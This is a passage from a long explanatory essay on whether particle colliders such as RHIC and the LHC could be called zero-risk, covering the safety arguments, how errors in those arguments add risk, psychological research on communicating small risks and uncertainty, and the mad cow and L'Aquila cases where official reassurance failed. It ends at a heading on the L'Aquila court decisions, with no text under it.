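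For these cases Giddings and Mangano turned to white dwarfs, the burnt-out cores of stars, which pack the mass of the Sun into a ball the size of the Earth. White dwarfs are dense enough to stop even a fast, neutral black hole. Cosmic rays would have made many such holes on any white dwarf whose magnetic field was too weak to keep the rays away. If the distance is above about 1.5 nanometres, a trapped hole would destroy the star in far less than a billion years. Giddings and Mangano listed eight suitable white dwarfs, four of them at least about a billion years old, though astronomers disagreed about the mass of one. The cases that white dwarfs exclude overlap with those in which the Earth is safe for other reasons, and together they cover every possible distance.

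Giddings and Mangano chose the assumption least favourable to their conclusion at each uncertain step. They assumed that black holes would grow as fast as possible inside the Earth and as slowly as possible inside the stars. They also considered neutron stars, which are denser still. A neutron star's strong magnetic field deflects cosmic rays, but many neutron stars orbit another star, and cosmic rays hitting that companion could make neutral black holes that fly straight into the neutron star. Giddings and Mangano acknowledged that this evidence is weaker because it depends on what the most energetic cosmic rays are made of.

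Johnson reports that the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga then published a paper arguing that, even so, nobody could rule out the black-hole scenario. Giddings and Mangano replied in the days before the LHC was due to start, and Johnson says they answered some of Plaga's points but not all. Johnson does not say whether the unanswered points were strong or whether Giddings and Mangano thought them not worth answering. Still, at least one astrophysicist remained unconvinced, and CERN went ahead without having settled every objection in print.

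Johnson thinks the sequence of confident conclusions, new discoveries and replacement arguments could suggest that the physicists were working towards a result they wanted. It could also be normal science, in which people repair an argument when they find a flaw in it. The sequence fits both readings, but it shows that an expert argument about black holes could fail within two years.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

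The most general objection to "zero" starts from such failures. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report cannot give the probability of a disaster. It can only give the probability on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

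The vertical line means "given". The first term is the risk if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is. The second term is the risk if the argument contains a serious error, multiplied by the chance of such an error.

They illustrate this with invented numbers. A report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. There is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and if it is, there is a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. Then

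P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001.

The result is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. If the report had said "impossible" instead of "one in a billion", the calculated part of the risk would disappear, but the total would still be about one in a million. Once a calculated risk is this small, lowering it further hardly changes the total, so it is more useful to check the argument or find another that does not depend on it.

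Even careful arguments and calculations can be wrong. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in top journals do. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. In 1954 American weapon designers expected the Castle Bravo bomb test to yield four to eight megatons. It yielded fifteen because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The supernova argument for RHIC's safety has about thirty steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing a mistake, which is far higher than the limit of 2 in a billion per year that it sets on the risk of catastrophe.

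None of this makes a disaster likely. An error in a safety argument removes a reason for confidence, but the chance of disaster given an error, P(X|not A), may still be tiny, because the danger would also have to be real. Physicists had to abandon their 1999 assurance that no foreseeable machine could make black holes, but the later analysis still found the LHC safe. The Brookhaven committee's first ceilings on the risk were ten times too high, an error on the side of caution. These few cases suggest that most errors are harmless, but they cannot show that only one in a million is harmful.

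Ord and colleagues concluded that CERN's report should not be treated as the final assessment of the LHC's safety. They supposed that the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being seriously flawed, and that society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths. Even then, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% for the risk to be acceptable, and they thought it unwise to assume so low a figure without a substantive argument.

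They may have been too severe here, for a reason they give themselves. Giddings and Mangano offer several arguments, and most errors would damage only one. If black holes turn out not to evaporate, the argument about charge still holds, and if that fails too, the argument about white dwarfs remains. The chance of disaster given an error in one argument is therefore much smaller than it would be for a report with only one argument.

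Having several safety arguments helps less if they can all fail together. If three independent arguments each have a one in 100 chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. But if there is a one in 10,000 chance that they share a wrong assumption that would make them all fail, the chance of losing all three is at least one in 10,000. These numbers, too, are only illustrations. The arguments from evaporation and the loss of charge do share their physics, as Giddings and Mangano say. The evidence from white dwarfs added so much because it depends mainly on gravity at larger distances and on the observed ages of stars.

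The formula also applies to Mangano's figure of 10⁻⁴⁰, the chance that one white dwarf would have survived if the danger were real. Numbers this small arise easily, since a star expected to catch 92 black holes has about a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of catching none. If the calculation is sound, the star's survival is overwhelming evidence against the danger. But nobody can be sure to one part in 10⁴⁰ that a calculation about cosmic rays, magnetic fields and hypothetical black holes is sound, so almost all the remaining doubt is about the argument itself.

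### What years of running the colliders add

RHIC and the LHC have both run for many years since then without causing a catastrophe. The LHC reached 8 trillion electronvolts per collision in its first run and 13 trillion in 2015, close to its design energy of 14 trillion. But these safe years are weaker evidence than they may seem. If we treat twenty of them as twenty white balls drawn from the urn, the 95% ceiling on the danger is still about 14% a year. Cosmic rays provide vastly more trials. Safe years also cannot rule out a slow disaster, since in some of the scenarios that Giddings and Mangano considered, a trapped black hole would need thousands of years to do noticeable harm.

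The data are more useful than the passage of time. An evaporating black hole would produce a distinctive spray of many particles, and physicists at the LHC have looked for such sprays without finding any. This makes it less likely that the collider can produce black holes at all, dangerous or not. But the searches don't test the step that worried people most, because a stable, neutral hole would leave no spray. Johnson had noticed that physicists wanted to rely on Hawking radiation before they switched on the LHC, even though the LHC was one of the few places where they might confirm it.

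Counting survival as evidence of safety is also a problem, because nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet. Even if such disasters were common in the universe, all living observers would be on planets that had escaped them, and would see the same reassuring history that we do. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, five years after RHIC started running. Ord and colleagues count it as a demonstrated flaw in RHIC's safety case.

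Survivorship bias matters most for vacuum decay, because a bubble of new vacuum travels at the speed of light and would have left nobody to observe it. The Brookhaven committee estimated that cosmic rays had produced about 10⁴⁷ sufficiently energetic collisions between iron nuclei in the part of the universe that could have affected us. From this it derived an upper limit of 2 × 10⁻²⁶ on the probability of disaster from gold collisions at RHIC. Tegmark and Bostrom avoided the bias by considering when planets form. If the universe were very dangerous, most observers should find themselves on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. Their corrected limit was 10⁻¹² a year for all such accelerator disasters, which is much higher than 10⁻²⁶ but accounts for the fact that we could only observe a universe in which we had survived.

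Distant stars largely avoid this difficulty, because people can watch a star explode and survive to report it. They could also have found that there were no old white dwarfs. Supernovae and dense stars are therefore stronger evidence than the Earth's survival, although the argument from the Earth is more memorable.

### Which "zero" the evidence supports

If "zero" means that accepted physics rules out the disaster, the arguments support the word for strangelets and black holes. Kent accepted this, even though he criticized the upper bounds on the probability. The claim is strong for black holes, because several well-tested principles would have to fail in a particular combination for a disaster to occur. It is somewhat weaker for strangelets, because theorists cannot reliably calculate the properties of strange matter and called its stability "unlikely, but not impossible".

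The safety arguments do not support the word "zero" if it means that observations exclude the disaster regardless of theory. Every upper limit on the risk depends on assumptions about how the hypothetical object would behave. For strangelets at RHIC, the limits were high enough that the committee turned to theory. The white dwarf argument comes closest to supporting "zero", because Giddings and Mangano assumed the worst at each uncertain step and still found that the survival of these stars ruled out the danger.

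"Zero" can also be a rounded estimate. Someone who has weighed the arguments may think the remaining chance of a black-hole disaster is so low that "no" is the only ordinary word for it. That judgement is defensible, and has been well supported since 2008, but it depends on how likely several good arguments are to be wrong together, which nobody has measured. For the probability to be exactly zero, a disaster would have to be impossible even if the arguments were wrong. No safety report has shown this, and it is hard to see how one could.

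## How people respond to no risk, a tiny risk and a number

Engelen said "zero" because he thought the public would hear "very small" as a warning. Calculations about stars can't test that idea, but psychologists and economists have tested parts of it, mostly with household chemicals, vaccines and phone masts. Their results apply only partly to a collider because, unlike these examples, it offers people no choice and would kill either everyone or no one.

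### What people pay to reach zero

*An Investigation of the Rationality of Consumer Valuations of Multiple Health Risks* (Viscusi, Magat and Huber, 1987) describes a survey of 1,519 shoppers at a mall and a hardware store in Greensboro, North Carolina. Each shopper examined a made-up brand of either insecticide or toilet-bowl cleaner. An interviewer explained that misuse caused two kinds of injury, such as skin poisoning and poisoning by inhalation, and that each kind occurred 15 times for every 10,000 bottles. The interviewer then asked how much more than the usual price ($10 for the insecticide, $2 for the cleaner) the shopper would pay for a safer version.

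Some of the safer versions prevented 5, 10 or all 15 injuries of both kinds. Viscusi and his co-authors used the answers to work out how much the average shopper valued each successive reduction.

| Product and household | From 15 injuries to 10 | From 10 to 5 | From 5 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecticide, no young children | $1.04 | $0.34 | $2.41 |
| Insecticide, young children | $1.84 | $0.54 | $5.71 |
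| Cleaner, no young children | $0.65 | $0.19 | $0.83 |
| Cleaner, young children | $0.99 | $0.24 | $0.99 |

Every step prevents the same number of injuries. Under standard economic theory, each further step should be worth a little less, and shoppers did value the second step less than the first. But they valued the last step four to eleven times as highly as the one before it. Most shoppers in each of the four groups (59% to 75%) valued the last step more than the middle one, and at most 11% valued it less.

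Viscusi and colleagues call this extra amount a certainty premium and suggest three reasons for it. A product with no risk spares people worry and the effort of thinking about odds. People may also overestimate small risks, so that removing one seems to achieve more than it does. The third reason comes from prospect theory, an account of how people choose under uncertainty by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In this theory, people act on a decision weight w(p) instead of the probability p. The weight is zero when p is zero, but for small probabilities it is larger than p. A common formula is

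w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

where γ is about 0.69 for losses. A chance of 15 in 10,000 then has a weight of about 111 in 10,000, a chance of 10 has a weight of 84, and a chance of 5 has a weight of 52. Removing the last five injuries therefore takes away 52 units of weight, while removing the five before them takes away only 32. The formula predicts a premium, but a much smaller one than these shoppers would pay, so worry may account for some of the rest.

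The same formula gives the BBC's 1 in 50 million a weight of about 1 in 200,000, as if the danger were about 240 times more likely. Tversky and Kahneman fitted the formula to far larger probabilities, so this only roughly illustrates what Engelen feared.

The interviewers also offered a slightly more dangerous product, with 16 injuries of each kind instead of 15. Between 62% and 77% of shoppers would not buy it at any price. Viscusi and colleagues think people exaggerate any increase above the level of risk they are used to. That matters for colliders, because a new machine adds a danger, however small, that people are not used to.

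All this supports Engelen's view that people see a big difference between "none" and "very small". But the prices were hypothetical, and the starting risk was 75,000 times higher than 1 in 50 million. The shoppers were also paying for a risk to disappear, not for the word "zero". A manufacturer who printed "no risk" on a bottle that still injured people would be charging extra for safety it didn't provide.

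### Small chances that all sound alike

People who recoil from any chance above zero may not care much how large the chance is. *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001) argues that this happens most when the outcome arouses strong feelings. For example, participants preferred cash to a kiss from a film star when both were certain, but preferred the kiss when there was only a small chance of getting either. Lowering the odds had reduced the appeal of the cash much more than that of the kiss.

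*Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* applies the same idea to dangers, arguing that when two risks involve the same dreadful outcome, people may value removing them almost equally, even if one is 20 times as likely as the other. If so, a physicist who lowers the published upper limit on the risk of ending the world from 1 in 50 million to 1 in a billion may do little to reassure the public.

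Not all the evidence fits. *A shocking experiment* (2007) had people choose between lotteries in which they could receive real electric shocks. The estimated decision weights were similar to those from earlier studies of losing money, so the prospect of pain did not seem to make people less sensitive to the odds. *Valuing Money and Things* offers an explanation for insensitivity to the odds that does not depend on emotion. People can roughly multiply a sum of money by a probability, but they cannot do this with a kiss or a holiday, so they pay less attention to the probability. A shock is not a sum of money either, so the 2007 result does not fit either explanation well. The shock experiment does show the same basic pattern of prospect theory as the older work, in which people give small chances too much weight.

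Emotion aside, people may lack a sense of scale. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) told people the probability of a serious accident at a chemical plant and studied whether they could tell safer plants from more dangerous ones. When people saw only a single figure, 1 in 100,000 worried them about as much as 1 in 10 million. They needed fairly rich context to judge the difference, particularly comparisons with other dangers of varying probability, such as car accidents. Kunreuther and colleagues explain this with Hsee's idea of evaluability, which is that people find it hard to judge a quantity on its own if they do not know what would count as high or low.

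A chemical accident is closer to a collider disaster than a spoiled insecticide purchase is, because the people at risk have not chosen it and many could die at once. The remedy is harder to apply to colliders. Kent's comparison with shark attacks gives people some feeling for the upper limit on RHIC's risk, but it also makes it easy to think about one swimmer at a time. It is hard to think of any familiar danger comparable to the limits he derived himself, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻²² a year. Most listeners would probably hear both as "tiny", although the first is ten million times the second.

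There is also evidence against Engelen's premise. *High Stakes Decision Making*, a review of research on rare disasters by Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues, describes how many people treat a very small risk as if it were zero and will pay nothing to insure against it. This may partly explain why so many householders in places that flood have no flood insurance. A laboratory gains nothing by telling such people that a risk is "zero" instead of "very small", because they already treat the two as the same.

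Some people ignore a small chance of harm, while others give the same chance far too much weight. Which reaction is more common probably depends on how vividly people imagine the harm. Few people worry about a river that last flooded before they were born. In September 2008, television channels were showing the Earth being swallowed, which must have led at least some viewers who had ignored the risk to give it far too much weight.

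### When reassurance causes worry

Cornelia Betsch and Katharina Sachse compared strong and weak denials of risk in two experiments described by the BPS Research Digest (2012). In the first, 115 people imagined being the parent of an eight-month-old baby whose doctor had recommended a vaccine against an invented disease. They read warnings like those on anti-vaccine websites, for example that multiple vaccines overwhelm a baby's immune system. Half then read weak denials, such as that there was "only sporadic evidence" of this, while the other half read strong ones, such as that there was "no evidence".

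The strong denials left people more worried about the vaccine and less willing to have the child vaccinated than the weak denials did. This is surprising, since the weak denials included an admission that some evidence of harm exists. The effect was larger among people who favoured complementary medicine and did not depend on whether participants were parents in real life.

In the second experiment, with 119 people, the denials came from either a drug company or a government health department. According to the BPS Research Digest, the strong wording backfired only when it came from the company, which people trusted less. Scientific American says more loosely that the effect grew when the source seemed untrustworthy. The difference matters for a laboratory because, if the Digest is right, a trusted institution can firmly deny a danger without doing harm.

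Betsch and Sachse could not show why the denials backfired. They suggest that an extreme statement may draw attention to the risk it denies, or provoke people who disagree into thinking of stronger counterarguments. They advise organisations to use moderate wording if they do not know how much the public trusts them.

CERN was in a similar position in 2008. Its audience had already heard frightening claims, and it did not know how many of them trusted it. Someone who thought physicists wanted their machine whatever the risk would have seen CERN as more like the drug company than the health department. But the experiments were small. If Betsch and Sachse divided the second sample evenly, each combination of source and wording had only about 30 people, too few to show reliably where the effect disappears. The strong wording was also "no evidence", which is a weaker claim than "no risk", and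 people may take it to mean that nobody has looked very hard.

Firm reassurance can also work. *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* compared 163 people who were given statements about how widely medical scientists agree on vaccination with 43 who were given none. On average, those given the statements were less concerned about the risks of vaccines (2.93 against 3.51), believed less in a link with autism (2.15 against 3.07) and supported vaccines more (6.21 against 5.66). The comparison group was small, but the differences are not trivial.

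The two results are compatible. A statement that nearly all the relevant scientists agree gives people some reason to accept the conclusion, and it does not depend on a single speaker who gains by persuading them. Physicists could honestly have made a similar statement about the LHC, but it would have been less persuasive to anyone who thought particle physicists shared an interest in the machine.

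A laboratory can also try to reassure people by showing how careful it is. *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception* (Wiedemann and Schütz, 2005) tested this approach in two experiments on mobile phones and their masts, whose radio waves many Europeans feared. Participants who read that the authorities were taking precautions, such as stricter limits or special protection for sensitive areas, were more concerned than those who did not. *Vorsorgeprinzip und Risikowahrnehmung des Mobilfunks* (Schütz and Wiedemann, 2005), a German article on the same subject, reports an experiment with 246 people in Austria.

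A follow-up study, *The Impacts of Precautionary Measures and the Disclosure of Scientific Uncertainty*, again found that precautions could increase worry, and that they did not increase people's trust in public health protection. Most later experiments also found increased worry, though many relied on students or other easily recruited volunteers, and the effect has varied between countries. One study that gave people full information brochures did not find the effect.

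Participants may have reasoned that nobody takes precautions against a danger that does not exist, which is a sensible inference when they know nothing else. But a safety review is itself a kind of precaution, so this inference creates a problem for anyone who wants physicists to take tiny risks seriously. When Brookhaven's director appointed a committee in 1999, some people could have concluded that there was something to investigate. A laboratory that keeps its safety work quiet to avoid this effect gives up its best evidence that people should believe it.

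### What admitted uncertainty does to trust

Scientists who prefer flat statements often fear that the public will take any admission of doubt as a sign of incompetence. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in four online experiments with a total of 4,249 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only a single figure. Others also saw a range around it, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 unemployed people. The rest read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

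Trust in the number averaged 4.52 among people who saw no uncertainty, 4.31 among those given a range and 3.51 among those given the vague sentence. Psychologists often express such gaps in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Across all four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and a vague sentence lowered it by 0.55. Trust in the people who produced the number hardly changed with a range, falling by 0.03, but fell by 0.21 with the vague sentence.

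It is reasonable to trust a figure a little less after learning that it is uncertain, but a vague caveat reduced trust several times as much as a precise one. Nelson's reported caveat, "but I could not prove it", was vague.

Two results from these experiments bear on risk bounds. In the second experiment, some people saw a range half as wide as the original and others saw one twice as wide, but the width made no clear difference to how uncertain the figure seemed. People noticed the doubt but paid little attention to its size, much as they do with tiny probabilities. In the third experiment, van der Bles and colleagues found that adding only the word "estimated" had no effect on how certain people thought the number was. People may not notice such a short qualifier. A risk bound depends on the words "at most", which are about as short, and the BBC's producers dropped them.

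The fourth experiment used figures on migration, a subject on which British people have strong opinions. Participants who disliked immigration trusted the numbers less, but they reacted to the uncertainty in the same way as everyone else. In October 2019, the researchers worked with BBC News on a real article about unemployment. Some visitors to the website saw that the rate had risen to 3.9%, and others saw the same figure with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Among the 1,531 readers who answered questions, those who saw the range thought the figure slightly less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians just as much.

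In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found similar results in a larger experiment with 10,519 people, using figures about COVID-19. Giving a range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it did not affect trust in its source.

Unlike estimates of catastrophic risk, unemployment figures describe something that has already happened and is not a matter of survival. They also have a best estimate in the middle of the range, whereas an upper limit on a collider's risk has no best estimate and no lower end except zero. Older studies of environmental health risks are a closer comparison, and their results are less reassuring. In their 2019 review, van der Bles and colleagues report that a stated range suggested honesty and competence to between 25% and 49% of participants in these studies, but dishonesty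 and incompetence to between 8% and 20%. In one of the studies, about a third thought that discussing a range made the government look less competent. A laboratory that states its doubts should therefore expect many people to think better of it and some to think worse.

### "No link" and "not ruled out"

The psychologist Robert Böhm and three colleagues ran the most direct recent test of how people respond to a plain denial of risk compared with an open possibility. In November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had replaced a statement on its website that there was no link between vaccines and autism with one that emphasised uncertainty. The researchers showed 2,989 American adults the old statement, the new one or neither, as LISAvienna's *Communication from the US health authority CDC fuels scepticism about vaccines* reports.

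People who read the new version thought side effects more likely, trusted the CDC less and were less inclined to get vaccinated. They were also more willing to accept ways of arguing typical of science denial, such as quoting studies selectively or demanding impossible standards of proof. CIDRAP's *Words matter* adds that the effect was similar whatever people's politics.

At first sight, this strongly supports Engelen. Nobody can rule out every possible danger, and people who hear that scientists have not ruled one out take it as a reason to worry. They also think less of the institution that told them, so admitting doubt did not earn trust in this case.

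But besides stating the limits of science, the new page accused health authorities of ignoring studies that supported a link, according to CIDRAP. That accusation alone could lower trust and encourage conspiracy theories, and the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of the words "not ruled out". The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) describes the study as evidence about "subtle changes in language", which understates what the new page said.

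Böhm's team wants any statement of doubt to be in proportion to the evidence and to come with a summary of what the research as a whole shows. It does not conclude that authorities should hide uncertainty. By that standard, "Nobody has ruled out that the collider will destroy the Earth" would be a poor sentence even in a candid answer, because it gives the remaining doubt without the reasons for confidence. An answer that begins with "No" and then explains how physicists know is closer to the old page than to the new one.

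### After a confident answer turns out to be wrong

Most of these experiments measured people's reactions within minutes, before events could prove the speaker wrong. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) added a second stage, in which the speaker turned out to have been too optimistic. In November 2020, they asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a COVID-19 vaccine. Half read a confident announcement that the vaccine was 60% effective and would significantly reduce infections. The other half read that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise figure, and that the vaccine would "hopefully" reduce infections. Everybody then learned that the best research put the figure nearer to 40%.

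Before the bad news, people who had read the confident announcement and people who had read the cautious one trusted the representative equally and were equally willing to be vaccinated. Afterwards, trust fell in both groups, but it fell further among those who had read the confident version, leaving a gap of 0.34 standard deviations. Their willingness to be vaccinated also fell further, although the resulting difference between the groups was small and might be due to chance. The cautious announcement was also wrong, since 40% lies outside its range, so admitting uncertainty limited the loss of trust even though the representative had not admitted enough.

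This is the clearest experimental evidence that people lose trust when a statement turns out to be false or stronger than its evidence. The gap is fairly small, and it comes from one imaginary announcement. Participants also started with little trust in the government's handling of the pandemic, averaging 2.13 out of 5, so they might have judged the announcement more harshly than usual.

If a collider destroyed the world, no one would be left to lose trust in the laboratory that had ruled it out. But people could learn that a safety argument had failed, as the 1999 assurance about black holes did in 2001, or that physicists had privately been less certain than their spokesmen. A laboratory that had said "zero" might then lose trust as the confident representative did, while one that had explained its reasoning would have prepared people for a correction.

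Michael Bang Petersen, a political scientist in Denmark, and his colleagues ran experiments with more than 13,000 people, half of them Danes and half Americans. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* reports their main result, that openness about the drawbacks of COVID-19 vaccines made people less willing to accept them but increased trust. Health officials may find that trade-off hard to accept, because fewer vaccinations can mean more deaths. The LHC doesn't need members of the public to agree to anything like a vaccination, so CERN could withstand some loss of enthusiasm more easily than a health department could, at least while its member governments kept funding it.

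More trust in science doesn't always make people follow scientists' advice, either. *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions* describes an experiment in which researchers got one group to trust science more than another, with averages of 5.0 and 4.3. The more trusting group was no more willing to keep its distance from others or wash its hands, and it was less willing to be vaccinated, at 4.9 against 5.3. The vaccination result surprised the researchers and may not hold up. Still, the experiment should make people cautious about assuming that an institution's influence on what people do rises and falls with their trust in it.

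Some survey evidence suggests that poor communication does lasting damage. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that, of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines, almost 35% said scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. About 91% of this group blamed communication they could not understand, and about 61% felt that important information was missing. These are people's own explanations of their attitudes, and some may have been looking for respectable reasons for doubts they already had. If they are right, though, lack of clarity was an even bigger problem than lack of candour, which is a reason to be careful about giving people risk bounds written with exponents.

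### What this means for the three answers

Engelen was right that many people hear a large difference between "none" and "very small", but he had less reason to assume that everyone does, since others round small risks down to zero on their own. The experiments cast more doubt on his next claim, that a flat denial will calm people who are afraid. Whether it does seems to depend on how much they trust the speaker, and the people who most need reassurance about a laboratory may be the ones who trust it least.

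Stating uncertainty precisely reduces trust only a little, at least when the subject is unemployment or COVID-19, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to publish a number. But Kent and Calogero hoped that people outside physics would help decide whether a risk was small enough, and people who react the same way to 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million would need a lot of help to do that. The number may be more useful to a court, a government adviser or a funding agency, where someone has time to make comparisons.

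Some indirect evidence supports telling people what has been ruled out and how firmly. Specific doubts do less harm than vague ones, and Kerr and colleagues' earlier trials found that balanced texts about vaccines and nuclear power kept people's trust. The CDC experiment suggests this approach can backfire if people hear the doubt without the conclusion. These studies did not test the approach's central premise, that listeners will remember the reason as well as the condition attached to it.

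None of these experiments compared the three answers for a danger that would kill everyone. Such a comparison would be inexpensive. Researchers could give worried people one of the three replies to the neighbour near Brookhaven and measure their fear and trust, then measure both again after telling them that a new theory had undermined one of the safety arguments. The second measurement would be more interesting, because the news could reduce trust most among people who had been told "zero".

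## What happened when official assurances failed

Governments have several times unintentionally carried out the second half of such an experiment. They assured people that something was safe, harm followed, and an inquiry or a court then compared what the experts had written with what officials had said. These records concern real fear and real deaths, which a questionnaire can't reproduce. They are also hard to interpret, because a disaster that exposes a false assurance frightens and angers people for other reasons too.

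### Mad cow disease

In November 1986 British government vets identified a new and always fatal brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), which newspapers called mad cow disease. It had spread through feed containing the remains of other animals. In 1988 the government asked the Oxford zoologist Richard Southwood and three colleagues to advise on the danger to people.

In their report of February 1989, they called the risk to humans "remote" and thought it most unlikely that BSE would affect human health. They also warned that the implications would be "extremely serious" if this assessment was wrong. Much of the confidence came from experience with scrapie, a related disease in sheep. In a 1989 answer to Lord Fanshawe, printed in Hansard, the record of Parliament, the government explained that sheep in Britain had carried scrapie for over 200 years, with no evidence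 that people had caught it.

The reasoning resembles the cosmic-ray argument, and it holds only if the new disease doesn't differ from the old one in a dangerous way. BSE did differ. In May 1990 vets announced that a pet cat had died of a similar disease, although nobody had known scrapie to infect cats. Southwood's group had added the warning because it saw that the comparison might fail. But the group had no equivalent of the white dwarfs that Giddings and Mangano used to test the difference that mattered most for black holes.

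At first the government passed the warning on. It told Lord Fanshawe that the implications of a mistake would be "serious", which left out "extremely" but kept the sense. It mentioned the warning less later, when people became frightened. After the cat's death, some schools stopped serving beef. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered a burger to his four-year-old daughter on camera, and the government's chief medical officer, Donald Acheson, declared that everyone could safely eat British beef.

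When officials said beef was safe, they had a reason that most listeners didn't know. Since November 1989 the law had required abattoirs to remove the brain, spinal cord and other organs most likely to carry the infection. "Beef is safe" could therefore mean either that people cannot catch BSE or that they might, but abattoirs were removing the dangerous parts. The second claim depended on abattoirs doing this properly, and in 1995 inspectors found carcasses with pieces of spinal cord still attached.

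On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that doctors had found ten cases of a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, in unusually young patients. The most likely explanation was that the patients had caught BSE before the 1989 rules took effect. The new form, variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, has killed 178 people in Britain.

A public inquiry under the judge Nicholas Phillips reported in October 2000. It found that the government "did not lie to the public about BSE", because ministers and officials had believed what they said. But they had been so preoccupied with preventing an overreaction that they ran what the inquiry called a "campaign of reassurance", which it judged a mistake. They had cited the Southwood report as settled science, when it was a provisional opinion. The inquiry also criticized Southwood's group for advising manufacturers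 to keep certain organs out of baby food without explaining why adults did not need the same protection.

According to the inquiry, the belief that BSE could not harm people also affected how rigorously officials carried out the measures to protect the public. An abattoir worker who has heard that beef is safe has less reason to check that all the spinal cord has been removed. In *'Too secret...too late'*, Southwood later complained that the agriculture ministry had been too soft on industry, and listed "over-optimistic interpretation of scientific advice" among the results. The ministry had at first banned animal remains from cattle feed for only six months, and his committee had to press for a permanent ban.

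It is harder to say whether the reassurance caused any deaths. Southwood wrote that nobody may ever be certain whether lax enforcement after 1989 caused any. The disease takes years to appear, and many victims had probably eaten infected meat before the rules existed and before Gummer bought the burger.

### L'Aquila

From December 2008, a long series of small earthquakes, which seismologists call a swarm, shook the area around L'Aquila in central Italy. A local amateur who claimed he could predict earthquakes alarmed people further. On 30 March 2009 a magnitude 4.1 tremor struck, and Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, called a meeting of scientific experts, to be held in the city the next day.

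Bertolaso's department said in a press release that the meeting would give citizens all the available information. But in a phone call intercepted by investigators and quoted by the Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano, he told a regional official that he wanted the meeting to "shut up any imbecile straight away" and to calm speculation and worry.

The experts' own remarks were more careful. In the minutes, as the Geological Society quotes them, the geophysicist Enzo Boschi called a large earthquake "improbable, although not impossible". The seismologist Claudio Eva said one was very unlikely but that nobody could rule it out. Blitz Quotidiano's copy of the minutes shows that Boschi meant a repeat, in the near future, of the earthquake that destroyed the city in 1703. The volcanologist Franco Barberi concluded that there was no reason to regard a series of small tremors as the forerunner of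 a big one. This was more reassuring than it needed to be. Most swarms end without a major earthquake, but one is more likely during a swarm than at a quiet time, even if the chance remains small.

The minutes are also imperfect evidence because they were written up and signed only after the earthquake, when everyone who had attended the meeting had good reason to want the caveats on record.

Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Civil Protection, gave the public a much simpler message. According to Times Higher Education's *Lessons from the L'Aquila earthquake*, he told an interviewer that there was "no danger" from the swarm. He said scientists had assured him that the tremors were a good sign because they were releasing energy from the fault. When the interviewer asked whether people should relax with a glass of wine, he agreed and recommended a Montepulciano.

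The claim about energy is wrong, and simple arithmetic shows why. The energy of an earthquake grows with its magnitude M roughly as 10 to the power of 1.5M. An earthquake of magnitude 6.3 therefore releases

10^(1.5 × (6.3 − 4.1)) = 10^3.3 ≈ 2,000

times as much energy as one of magnitude 4.1, the largest tremor of that March. Compared with a tremor of magnitude 2.5, about the largest in the swarm's earlier weeks, the factor is about 500,000. A few hundred small shocks could not have emptied the fault. Scientific American's *Italian Seismologists on Trial for Manslaughter for Bad Quake Prediction* points out that the "no danger" statement does not appear in the minutes and that Boschi was among the seismologists who later criticized it as unfounded.

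Accounts differ about when De Bernardinis made the statement. Scientific American places it at the press conference after the meeting, while Times Higher Education and Nature's *Italian court finds seismologists guilty of manslaughter* say he spoke to the media before the meeting. If the latter two are right, he announced the experts' conclusion before they had met, rather than garbling one they had already reached. At the meeting itself, a member of the local council thanked the scientists because their statements would allow her to "reassure" the public. The assurance that no major earthquake was on the way was repeated at the press conference that followed.

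The magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck L'Aquila at 3:32 in the morning on 6 April and killed 309 people. Many families there customarily spent the night outdoors after a tremor. *At Fault?* (Hall, 2011) describes how Vincenzo Vittorini, a surgeon, felt the shocks the evening before, remembered the official statements and persuaded his wife and daughter to stay in their apartment. The building collapsed, and his wife and daughter died.

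### What the courts decided

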